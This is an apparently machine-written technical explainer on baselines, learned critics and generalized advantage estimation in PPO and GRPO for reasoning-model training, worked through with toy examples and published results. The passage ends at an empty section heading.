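# Learned critics and group baselines in PPO and GRPO for long reasoning traces

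## What a baseline does in policy-gradient training

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement-learning algorithms of the policy-gradient type. Developers now use both to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model (the "policy") writes responses, a program scores them, and a training step makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and the tokens of worse ones less probable. To set the expected score, PPO trains a second network, called a critic or value model, to predict at every point in a response how likely it is to end in a correct answer. GRPO uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a second network.

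Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became the standard way to train chat models on human preferences. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, did well without one. People cited lower memory use, greater simplicity and the unreliability of learned value estimates. More recently, critic-based methods have again performed well against GRPO, so whether to use a critic is once more an open question.

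### One reward, thousands of tokens

A training step starts from a prompt $x$, say a competition problem. The policy samples a response $y$ one token at a time, a checker compares the final answer with the reference answer, and the response earns a single outcome reward $R$, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Responses can be very long. In their experiments Wei and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens for a mathematics solution and a context of 65,536 tokens for an agent typing commands into a computer terminal, and each attempt still ended in one number. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. (Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, many reasoning runs switch it off, and nothing below depends on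 it.)

To analyze individual tokens, researchers treat generating a response as a sequence of decisions. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) gives the usual formulation. The state at step $t$ is the prefix $s_t$, which consists of the prompt and all tokens generated so far. The action is the next token $y_t$. Appending that token fully determines the next prefix, unlike in robotics, where the same motor command can move a robot to different places. The reward is zero at every step except the last, and later rewards are not discounted.

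The value of a prefix is the expected outcome reward if the current policy continues from it:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[R \mid s_t].$$

With 0/1 rewards this is simply the probability of success. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing it, minus the value of the prefix where the policy chose it. Since appending a token is deterministic and no reward arrives midway, the definition reduces to a difference of two values:

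$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $R$ in place of $V(s_{t+1})$ at the final token. So an advantage is the change in the chance of success that one token brings about. Added up along a response, the advantages cancel in pairs and leave $R - V(x)$, the surprise in the outcome. Dividing that surprise correctly among thousands of tokens is what the field calls credit assignment.

In the *two-route problem*, a toy example used throughout, the first step of a solution picks route A or route B with probability 0.5 each. Continuations succeed with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and nothing the policy writes after that first step changes these probabilities until it writes the answer. The prompt's value is therefore $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. Picking A has an advantage of $0.9 - 0.5 = +0.4$, and picking B has an advantage of $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$.

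Real solutions follow a somewhat similar pattern. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the probability of success at points along solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and found that most reasoning steps barely changed it. In the solution they print, a single step determines whether the attempt succeeds.

### The policy gradient

The checker has no derivative, so nobody can push a gradient through it. The way around this is to differentiate the probabilities of the responses instead. For a fixed prompt, $J$ is the sum over all responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$. Only the probability depends on $\theta$, and for any probability $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this turns the gradient back into an average over sampled responses:

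$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\,\big[R\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Write $z_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the *score* of token $t$, the direction in weight space that makes this token more probable at this prefix. Then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\sum_t R\, z_t\Big].$$

This is the REINFORCE estimator, the oldest policy-gradient method, and it is crude. It gives every token in a correct response a weight of 1, including those in wrong turns that the response later recovered from. A failed response gets a weight of 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient.

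### Subtracting a baseline

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the reward before multiplying by the score. It may look as if this would change the gradient, but the expected change is exactly zero. Fix a prefix and average over the next token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[b(s_t)\, z_t\big] = b(s_t) \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

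The probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are. An update can only move probability from some tokens to others, so giving every token the same bonus doesn't change the average update.

The proof requires only that $b$ not depend on the token whose score it multiplies. An inaccurate baseline therefore wastes samples but does not change the average gradient estimate. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the general version, in which the baseline may be any function of everything sampled before the current action. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states the matching condition for baselines built from other responses, which is that the baseline for a response must be independent of that response. The average reward of the *other* responses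 to the prompt meets this condition, but an average that includes the response's own reward violates it, though only slightly when the group is large.

Now choose the value of the prefix as the baseline. Averaged over everything that might follow token $y_t$, the weight $R - V(s_t)$ equals the advantage, which gives the form that most of the literature starts from:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, y_t)\, z_t\Big].$$

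In the two-route problem, weighting the score by exact advantages gives the same expected gradient as weighting it by the raw reward. Suppose a single parameter controls the first step, and the probability of A is the logistic function of that parameter. When this probability is 0.5, the score is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. With the raw reward, the expected gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. With exact advantages, it is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

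### Bias, variance and batch size

The averages agree, but single responses behave very differently. In the same example, the raw reward yields a gradient estimate with a variance of 0.085 per response. Subtracting the prompt's value of 0.5 brings that down to 0.0225, so training without the baseline needs nearly four times as many responses for the same precision. The exact advantage gives 0.2 from every response, with no scatter at all. (Nobody has the exact advantage, of course.)

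Two words cover the ways in which an estimate can go wrong. The *bias* of a gradient estimate is the gap between its average and the true policy gradient. The *variance* is its scatter around its own average. Since a gradient is a long vector, the usual convention, which *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) follows, adds up the variances of all its components. If $B$ is the batch size, the number of responses behind one update, the expected squared error of the batch gradient splits, as Wei and colleagues write it, into

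$$\text{squared error} = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $V$ is now the variance contributed by a single response. A larger batch shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone.

Whether a critic works better than a plain average can depend on the number of responses per update. Suppose a critic predicts 0.6 for the prefix after route A, where the true value is 0.9, and is right everywhere else. Suppose also that the training code uses the critic's prediction in place of the actual reward, which is called bootstrapping. The weight on route A falls from $+0.4$ to $+0.1$, and the expected gradient falls from 0.2 to 0.125. Because the estimate no longer depends on how the continuation turns out, its variance is only about 0.0056, a quarter of the 0.0225 obtained with the real reward and a baseline of 0.5. But it also has a squared bias of about 0.0056, which averaging over more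 responses doesn't reduce. The bootstrapped estimate therefore has half the squared error with one response per update, the same error with three, and about 25 times the error with a hundred.

The faulty 0.6 causes bias only because it replaces the real reward. If the code had kept that reward and subtracted 0.6 as a baseline for the tokens after route A, there would be no bias.

Schulman and colleagues (2015) considered bias more harmful than variance because it can leave the algorithm at a solution that is not a local optimum, even with unlimited samples. That is a fair warning, but practitioners never have unlimited samples, and variance is a particular problem for long responses. With a reward between 0 and 1 and no baseline, the variance from one response cannot exceed the expected squared norm of its summed scores. Scores at different positions are uncorrelated (by the same zero-average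 identity as in the proof above), so their expected squared norms add. If each is at most $C$, a response of $T$ tokens has a variance of at most $C\,T$. Wei and colleagues use this bound to motivate their experiments on task length. It is only an upper bound, and tokens the policy was nearly certain to write contribute little to the sum.

Training with group-average baselines can become unstable. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with these baselines. Scores in these runs improved for hundreds of steps, then the size of the gradient suddenly surged and the scores fell. The researchers attribute the collapse to gradient variance, which rose at the same time. Other faults can also cause a collapse, such as a mismatch between the policy that generates the responses and the one being trained.

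### Why the value of the prefix is a good choice

Any permitted baseline leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, so we compare baselines by the variance of that estimate. In the two-route problem, each token after the first step has weight $R - b$, and its contribution to the variance grows with the square of that weight.

After route A, using the prompt's value of 0.5 as the baseline gives a weight of $+0.5$ on success and $-0.5$ on failure, for a mean square of 0.25. Using the prefix's value of 0.9 gives a weight of $+0.1$ on success, which happens nine times in ten, and $-0.9$ on failure, for a mean square of $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$.

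| Baseline | Mean squared weight after A | Mean squared weight after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Value of the prompt (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value of the prefix (0.9 or 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the route B column, subtracting the prompt's value makes the weights larger than subtracting nothing, because most responses on that route fail and a failure has a weight of zero without a baseline. A baseline that fits the prompt can fit a particular prefix badly, and the fit gets worse as a long response's expected reward moves further from the prompt's average.

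These numbers follow from an identity that Zeng and colleagues put at the start of their argument. The mean squared weight at a prefix equals the variance of the reward there plus $(V - b)^2$. No baseline can remove the reward variance, but the second term is zero when $b$ equals the value $V$. In the example after route A, the mean squared weight of 0.25 is the reward variance of 0.09 plus $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

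That would settle the matter if every score had the same length, but scores differ. The quantity to minimise for one token is the average of $\|z_t\|^2 (R - b)^2$, and setting its derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\|z_t\|^2 R]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\|z_t\|^2]},$$

the mean reward weighted by squared score length. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) goes through the same minimisation for a whole response. This is why Zeng and colleagues call the value function a heuristic, if a very widely used one.

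In the two-route problem as it stands, the heuristic loses nothing at the first step, because both routes are equally probable and their scores are equally long. If the policy instead picks A nine times in ten, the prompt's value rises to 0.82. Li and colleagues approximate the squared score length by its counterpart at the model's output layer, $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, which the training code can compute from the token probabilities. This is 0.02 for the common choice A and 1.62 for the rare choice B. Rare tokens have longer scores, so the best baseline, 0.18, is close to the usual reward after B. Measured at the output layer, the first-step variance is 0.016 with that baseline and 0.022 with none. With the textbook baseline, the value of 0.82, it is 0.090, about four times as high as with no baseline.

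That case is extreme, and the value is still used as a baseline for two reasons. First, computing exact score lengths would take a separate backward pass through the model for every token. Second, where the choice of the next token does not change the chance of success, score length and reward are unrelated, and $b^*$ exactly equals the value of the prefix. If most steps barely change the odds, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, then the value is close to the best single-token baseline over most of a response, though it can be poor at the few lopsided decisions that matter. Schulman and colleagues wrote in 2015 that weighting by the advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance", which allows for such exceptions.

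The single-token calculation also leaves out how the noise of different tokens combines. Li and colleagues account for this by weighting each response's reward by the squared score lengths accumulated up to the current position. With four responses per prompt, their baseline matched the performance of groups of 32, and they report using over 65% fewer tokens. So, at least in their set-up, a different baseline can improve on the value function.

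### The clipped objective, and three places to get a baseline

PPO and GRPO do not apply the policy gradient quite as written above. Generating responses is expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch (Lambert gives one to four as common practice), and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

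$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

the token's probability now over its probability when the old policy sampled it. It then maximises, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number, 0.2 in the original paper's example.

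In the first step of the two-route problem, A and B each have probability 0.5 and the advantages are exact. For route A, the objective grows with the probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, at a probability of 0.6. Beyond that it is flat and the gradient is zero. For route B, the objective is flat once the probability falls below 0.4. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of A has dropped to 0.3, the ratio is 0.6. With A's advantage of 0.4, the unclipped term is 0.24 and the clipped term is 0.32. The objective uses the smaller, unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the next step can raise A's probability again.

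In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring them on a scale where 0 is the random starting policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The variant with neither clipping nor a penalty scored $-0.39$, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Language-model trainers have since varied the method but kept its purpose. Wei and colleagues, for instance, used a mask that drops a token once its ratio leaves the range from 0.5 to 5.

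At the first gradient step on a fresh batch every ratio is 1, and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the plain policy-gradient formula with $\hat A_t$ as the weight. On later steps the correspondence loosens, and so do the exact statements about bias. GRPO takes over the clipped form. What it changes is the way to compute $\hat A_t$, and for that there are three sources of a baseline in use:

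- A learned critic predicts the value of every prefix in one pass over the response, and PPO can also bootstrap from those predictions to an adjustable degree.
- The group mean, GRPO's choice, is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, and it serves as the baseline for all their tokens, however far the response has moved from the prompt.
- Sampled continuations estimate a prefix's value directly: the policy finishes the response several times from that point, and the average reward of those attempts is the baseline.

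## How PPO turns a value model's predictions into token advantages

The parameter λ sets how much PPO relies on its critic's predictions rather than the reward. Early attempts to train long reasoning traces with PPO failed badly, and the main fixes change λ or how developers train the critic.

### From predictions to advantages

The critic is usually a language model about the same size as the policy, with an output layer that returns one number instead of a probability for each possible next token. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer at 112 GB. That is 16 bytes per parameter, the usual figure for the Adam optimizer in mixed precision: 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a full-precision copy and two running averages. At the same rate, a critic as large as the 32-billion-parameter models discussed below would need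 about 512 GB.

Once the checker has scored a batch of responses, the critic predicts a value $\hat V(s_t)$ for every prefix of each one, from the bare prompt $s_1 = x$ to the prefix $s_T$ just before the last token. The training code then compares neighbouring predictions. The *one-step error* of a token is

$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R - \hat V(s_T).$$

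If the critic were exact, the one-step error of every token before the last would be its advantage, as defined earlier. Since it isn't, the code also looks further ahead. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds up the errors of all later tokens with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T.$$

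(The general formula has a discount factor as well. Language-model trainers usually set it to 1, so it drops out.)

At λ = 0 only the token's own one-step error remains. At λ = 1 the predictions in the middle cancel in pairs, which leaves $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the reward minus the predicted value. For settings in between, collecting the terms gives

$$\hat A_t = \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t} R}_{\text{weighted average of what came later}} \;-\; \hat V(s_t).$$

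GAE compares the prediction at the current prefix with a weighted average of later predictions and the real reward. The weights add up to 1, and the real reward has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$.

The critic's training target at a prefix is the same weighted average as in the formula, and its loss is the squared difference between that target and its prediction. The code holds the target fixed during the step. If λ is 1, the target is $R$ at every prefix of the response, and the critic solves an ordinary regression problem. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average reward of the responses that begin with a prefix, which is the prefix's value. In practice, nearly every long prefix occurs only once, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

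In their control experiments, Wei and colleagues computed the advantages before fitting the critic to the current batch. If the critic had already trained on a response's reward, its predictions would depend on that reward and would no longer be a valid baseline for it.

### How critic errors reach the gradient

Take a response in the two-route problem that picks route A and then fails anyway, as one in ten do. Let $n$ be the number of tokens after the first. An exact critic predicts 0.5 for the prompt and 0.9 for every prefix after A. The first token's one-step error is $+0.4$, the errors in the middle are zero, and the last token's error is $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. The advantage of picking A in this response is therefore

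$$\hat A_1 = 0.4 - 0.9\,\lambda^{n},$$

which is $-0.5$ at λ = 1 and $+0.4$ at λ = 0.

At λ = 1 the failed response gives the first token an advantage of $-0.5$, although A was the better choice. Nine in ten responses on route A succeed and give $+0.5$, so the average is still positive, at $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = +0.4$. At λ = 0 the first token gets $+0.4$ in every response on route A, and the last token, where the policy wrote the wrong answer, gets the negative advantage for the failure.

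We can replace the exact critic with either of two bad ones. A flat critic predicts 0.5 everywhere, so its predictions reflect only how hard the prompt is, not the solution. A reversed critic predicts 0.5 for the prompt, 0.4 after A and 0.6 after B.

| Critic's prediction after A | Advantage of A in the failed response, λ = 1 | Same, λ = 0 | Average advantage of A, λ = 1 | Same, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
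| 0.9 (exact) | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 (flat) | −0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 (reversed) | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

At λ = 1, the choice of critic doesn't affect the first token's advantage, because that advantage uses only the prediction for the prompt. At λ = 0, the policy learns nothing about which route to take if the critic is flat, and steadily learns to take the worse one if the critic is reversed.

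For λ between 0 and 1, the harm from the reversed critic depends on the length of the response. A's average advantage is $-0.1 + 0.5\,\lambda^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens after the choice. At λ = 0.95, this is positive with 31 tokens after the choice and negative with 32. At λ = 0.99, it becomes negative after about 160 tokens. So a value of λ that corrects the critic's mistake in a short response can fail to correct it in a long one.

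By the baseline rule, errors in the subtracted prediction $\hat V(s_t)$ cancel on average. Errors in the predictions at later prefixes may not cancel, because those predictions depend on the token that the policy chose at $s_t$. Some errors are still harmless. For example, a critic that is 0.1 too high at every prefix still gives $+0.4$ to A and $-0.4$ to B at λ = 0. Bootstrapping becomes biased when the critic's error differs between choices, as it does for a flat or reversed critic.

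Setting λ below 1 can still be useful because it reduces variance. With the exact critic, the variance of A's advantage across responses is $0.09\,\lambda^{2n}$, which falls from 0.09 at λ = 1 to 0 at λ = 0.

### The reward fades over a long response

Most open-source PPO code defaults to λ = 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces this value to work on simulated robots and Atari games. In those tasks, rewards arrive throughout an episode, and their sum is noisy enough that reducing variance is worth some bias. A reasoning trace has one reward, at the end, and its weight in token $t$'s advantage, $\lambda^{T-t}$, shrinks exponentially with the token's distance from the end.

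| λ | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens before the end | 10,000 tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

With λ = 0.95, the outcome has almost no direct effect on the advantage of any token more than 100 tokens from the end. The advantages of early tokens, including those where the model chooses its approach, depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions.

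That might be acceptable if the critic were good, but the same decay can also impair the critic's training. If its targets also use λ = 0.95, the target for an early prefix consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions a few dozen tokens later, which in turn depend on still later predictions. Information about which responses succeeded enters at the end and takes many updates to reach the early prefixes. Yuan and colleagues add that these targets change whenever the network does, which tends to make training unstable. Using $R$ itself as the target avoids both the delay and the changing targets.

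### VC-PPO and the collapse of response length

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance studied why PPO fails on long reasoning. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on a few dozen examples to write out its thinking before answering. Then they trained it with PPO on hard synthetic problems and past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Following common practice, they set λ to 0.95 and started the critic from a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter.

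The checker scored only the final answer, so it did not favour short responses, and the runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The remaining possible cause was the advantages. When the team plotted them by position, they were most positive for early tokens. This happened because the reward model had been trained to score a response only at its final token, so it scores an unfinished response like a poor one. When it is used as a critic, its predictions start low and rise as the response gets longer, so the one-step errors tend to be positive whether or not the reasoning is good.

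Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to favour early tokens and therefore writes less. This step needs more argument, because a bonus that depends only on position applies to every token the policy might have chosen there, so it cancels on average by the baseline identity. The choice between stopping and continuing is different, because stopping brings the real reward while continuing brings, in effect, the critic's prediction. Suppose answering now would succeed 30% of the time and further reasoning would raise this to 60%, but the critic predicts only 0.2 for the unfinished continuation. At λ = 0, stopping has an average advantage of $0.3 - \hat V(s_t)$ and continuing has $0.2 - \hat V(s_t)$. Training then shifts probability towards stopping, even though stopping halves the chance of success. At λ = 0.95, with thousands of tokens still to go, the result is nearly the same.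 This mechanism is inferred from the formula, and the team did not measure it.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. One is *value pretraining*, which happens before any reinforcement learning. They freeze the policy, sample responses from it continuously, and train the critic on the actual outcomes (λ = 1) until its loss is low. The loss fell quickly at first, then slowly. They interpret the quick drop as the critic adjusting to the scale of the rewards, and the slow decline as the critic learning which tokens help. With a pretrained critic, the responses no longer collapsed.

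The amount of critic pretraining seems to matter. After 100 steps of policy training, the model scored 20.6% on AIME with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suggests that the critic overfits if it is pretrained for too long.

The other change, *Decoupled-GAE*, gives the critic and the policy (the "actor") separate values of λ. The critic trains at λ = 1, so the outcome reaches every prefix without decay. The actor uses a lower λ to reduce variance. Yuan and colleagues argue that noisy targets harm the critic's regression less than noisy advantages harm the policy update.

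In the comparison with an 8,000-token context, pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and pass@32 is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests.

| Run (8,000-token context) | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
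| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO without Decoupled-GAE | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 1.0 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

At a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. The gain was largely confined to competition mathematics, which made up most of the training data. On GPQA, GRPO was slightly ahead (49.4 to 48.8), and on Codeforces the two were almost level. The AIME test has only 30 problems and the tables give one figure per setting, so small differences, such as the one between the 0.95 and 0.99 settings, mean little. The rise from 5.6 to 41.9 is too large to discount for these reasons.

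In the row "without Decoupled-GAE", the actor and critic both seem to have used λ = 1, although one would expect the critic to have gone back to training at 0.95. The row's AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those for an actor λ of 1.0, though the Codeforces scores differ (9.9 against 8.4) and the paper doesn't explain why. If both did use λ = 1, the drop from 41.9 to 29.4 measures the effect of a noisier actor and isn't evidence that decayed targets harm the critic. No other row isolates the effect of decayed targets. The VC-PPO row has the same AIME pass@1 and Codeforces scores as the run at 0.99, although the text gives the actor's λ as 0.95. This hardly matters for the comparison with GRPO, since the run at 0.95 scored 41.3.

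Yuan and colleagues also make a theoretical claim that is too strong. To justify using a critic trained with a different λ from the actor's, they argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation rewrites GAE as a blend of later predictions and the final reward, minus $\hat V(s_t)$, and then drops the subtracted term because it averages to zero. Dropping that term is correct, but the later predictions remain, and they depend on the token chosen. The reversed critic is a counterexample because at λ = 0 it gives A an advantage of $-0.1$ when the true advantage is $+0.4$. The claim holds in full only at λ = 1. It is safe to claim only that separating the two values of λ adds no bias of its own. If training at λ = 1 makes the critic more accurate, it should also reduce the bias from the actor's bootstrapping.

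### VAPO and a λ that grows with length

A fixed λ looks the same distance ahead in every response. At 0.95 that is about 20 tokens, since the weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ sum to $1/(1-\lambda)$. In *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping ByteDance team made this distance a fixed fraction α of the response length $T$. Setting $1/(1-\lambda) = \alpha T$ gives

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

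The paper sets α = 0.05, so a response of 400 tokens has λ = 0.95, and one of 10,000 tokens has λ = 0.998, which extends the advantage estimates about 500 tokens ahead. The critic still trains at λ = 1.

It would be natural to assume that this restores the reward to the early tokens, but it doesn't. As Wei and colleagues work out, the weight on the real reward at the first token of a long response is

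$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}\Big)^{T-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

whatever the length. For α = 0.05 that is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. What changes is how far back the reward reaches. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the reward has a weight of more than 10% over roughly the last 1,150 tokens, compared with the last 45 at λ = 0.95. Before that point, the policy learns from the critic's predictions alone. Wei and colleagues tested α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which leave weights of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 at the first token. Even the run they describe as heavily bootstrapped relied on its critic less than VAPO does.

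The team started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model without fine-tuning it on worked examples. VAPO reached 60.4 on AIME 2024 within 5,000 gradient steps, and three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. The team lists scores of 5 for plain PPO, 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model of the same size, and 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that also has no critic. Plain PPO ended up answering without reasoning, as expected from the stopping argument above. The team then removed the parts of VAPO one at a time.

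| Part removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None (full VAPO) | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for actor and critic | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit (0.28 instead of 0.2) | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| Sampling 16 responses per prompt | 55 |

The three largest drops come from changes to the critic or the advantages. Removing value pretraining brings back the collapse, which supports VC-PPO's diagnosis with a run that the VC-PPO tables lack. Yue and colleagues attribute the 27-point drop in the second row to the exponential decay of the reward, so in this run they apparently returned the critic to a λ below 1. If so, this is another run that the VC-PPO tables lack, and it is the most direct evidence here that decayed targets harm the critic.

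VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is harder to interpret. Four of VAPO's seven parts don't involve the critic, and two of those, the clipping limit and the equal token weights, come from DAPO. A third, the imitation loss, is not in DAPO but would work just as well without a critic. Without this loss, VAPO scores 54, only four points above DAPO on a 30-problem test. VAPO shows that PPO with a well-trained critic can compete with the best critic-free methods of its time, but matched runs are needed to measure how much of the lead comes from the critic.

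The case for a length-dependent λ also depends on the critic being imperfect. With exact values, λ = 0 gives the exact advantage at any length, so λ would not need to vary with length. This contradicts Yue and colleagues' claim that a static λ may be inadequate even with a perfect value model.

### Why results at λ = 1 disagree

In VC-PPO, setting the actor's λ to 1 lowered the score by 12 points, but other groups have had good results with that setting. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model that activates 2.4 billion parameters per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO, which doesn't require tuning λ or keeping a critic in memory.

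The two algorithms penalize drift from a reference model differently, which complicates this comparison. GRPO adds the penalty to its loss, while PPO, as DeepSeek-AI describes it, applies the penalty as a negative reward at every token. These rewards add up along the response, so PPO may discourage length as well as drift. That could explain why PPO at λ = 1 fell just short of GRPO. It's a less likely explanation for the gap between the two PPO runs, which presumably had the same penalty.

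Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project by Hu and colleagues, is another case in favour of λ = 1. Yue and colleagues report that it trains a value model but replaces GAE with Monte Carlo estimation, which amounts to PPO at λ = 1. They also report that it performs about as well as GRPO and DAPO. In the simulated control tasks of Wei and colleagues, which were scored from 0 to 1, PPO at λ = 1 came within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size.

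The results may disagree largely because DeepSeek's change to the actor's λ also affected the critic. DeepSeek mentions only one λ, which in standard PPO also sets the critic's targets, so raising it from 0.95 to 1 would have both improved the critic and removed the actor's bootstrapping bias. In VC-PPO, the critic was pretrained and used λ = 1 in every run of the λ comparison, so the actor had less bias to remove, and raising its λ to 1 mainly added variance. If so, both results can be right, because 1 can be better than 0.95 when the actor and critic must share one λ, while a value slightly below 1 can be better for the actor when the critic is already accurate.

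Batch size probably also matters, since larger batches average out the noise of λ = 1 but not the bias of a lower λ. Wei and colleagues found this pattern when they varied bootstrapping and batch size together. Yuan and colleagues compared runs under a limited training budget, where a noisier update could fall behind even if it would have caught up later. They did only one run per setting, so chance may account for some of the 12 points.

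*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most negative report on λ = 1, based on very small training sets. The researchers used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout. At λ = 1, the critic's targets began to grow exponentially around step 100. On four MATH problems that the model could sometimes solve, training at λ = 1 was stable after a brief disturbance, but responses took far longer to shorten than in runs at λ = 0.95. The comparison is uneven because the runs at 0.95 used eight problems. The researchers conclude that a λ below 1 is critical for robust training.

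They argue theoretically that at λ = 1 the effect of critic errors on the average loss can grow in proportion to response length. This assumes that every one-step error could be as large as possible and have the same sign. But at λ = 1 these errors telescope, so their sum is the difference between two predictions. If the critic's output has a limited range, that difference is also limited, even over 20,000 tokens.

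The exploding targets are similarly odd, because at λ = 1 the predictions cancel out of the critic's target and leave only the reward, which was always −0.5 in that run. Exponential growth in the target therefore suggests an implementation fault, such as a nonzero prediction after the final token. Until someone rules out such a fault, the run is weak evidence against λ = 1 itself. The slow training on the solvable problems is more believable, because each update averaged the noise over only 32 responses, eight for each of four problems.

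## Why trained value models misjudge partial reasoning

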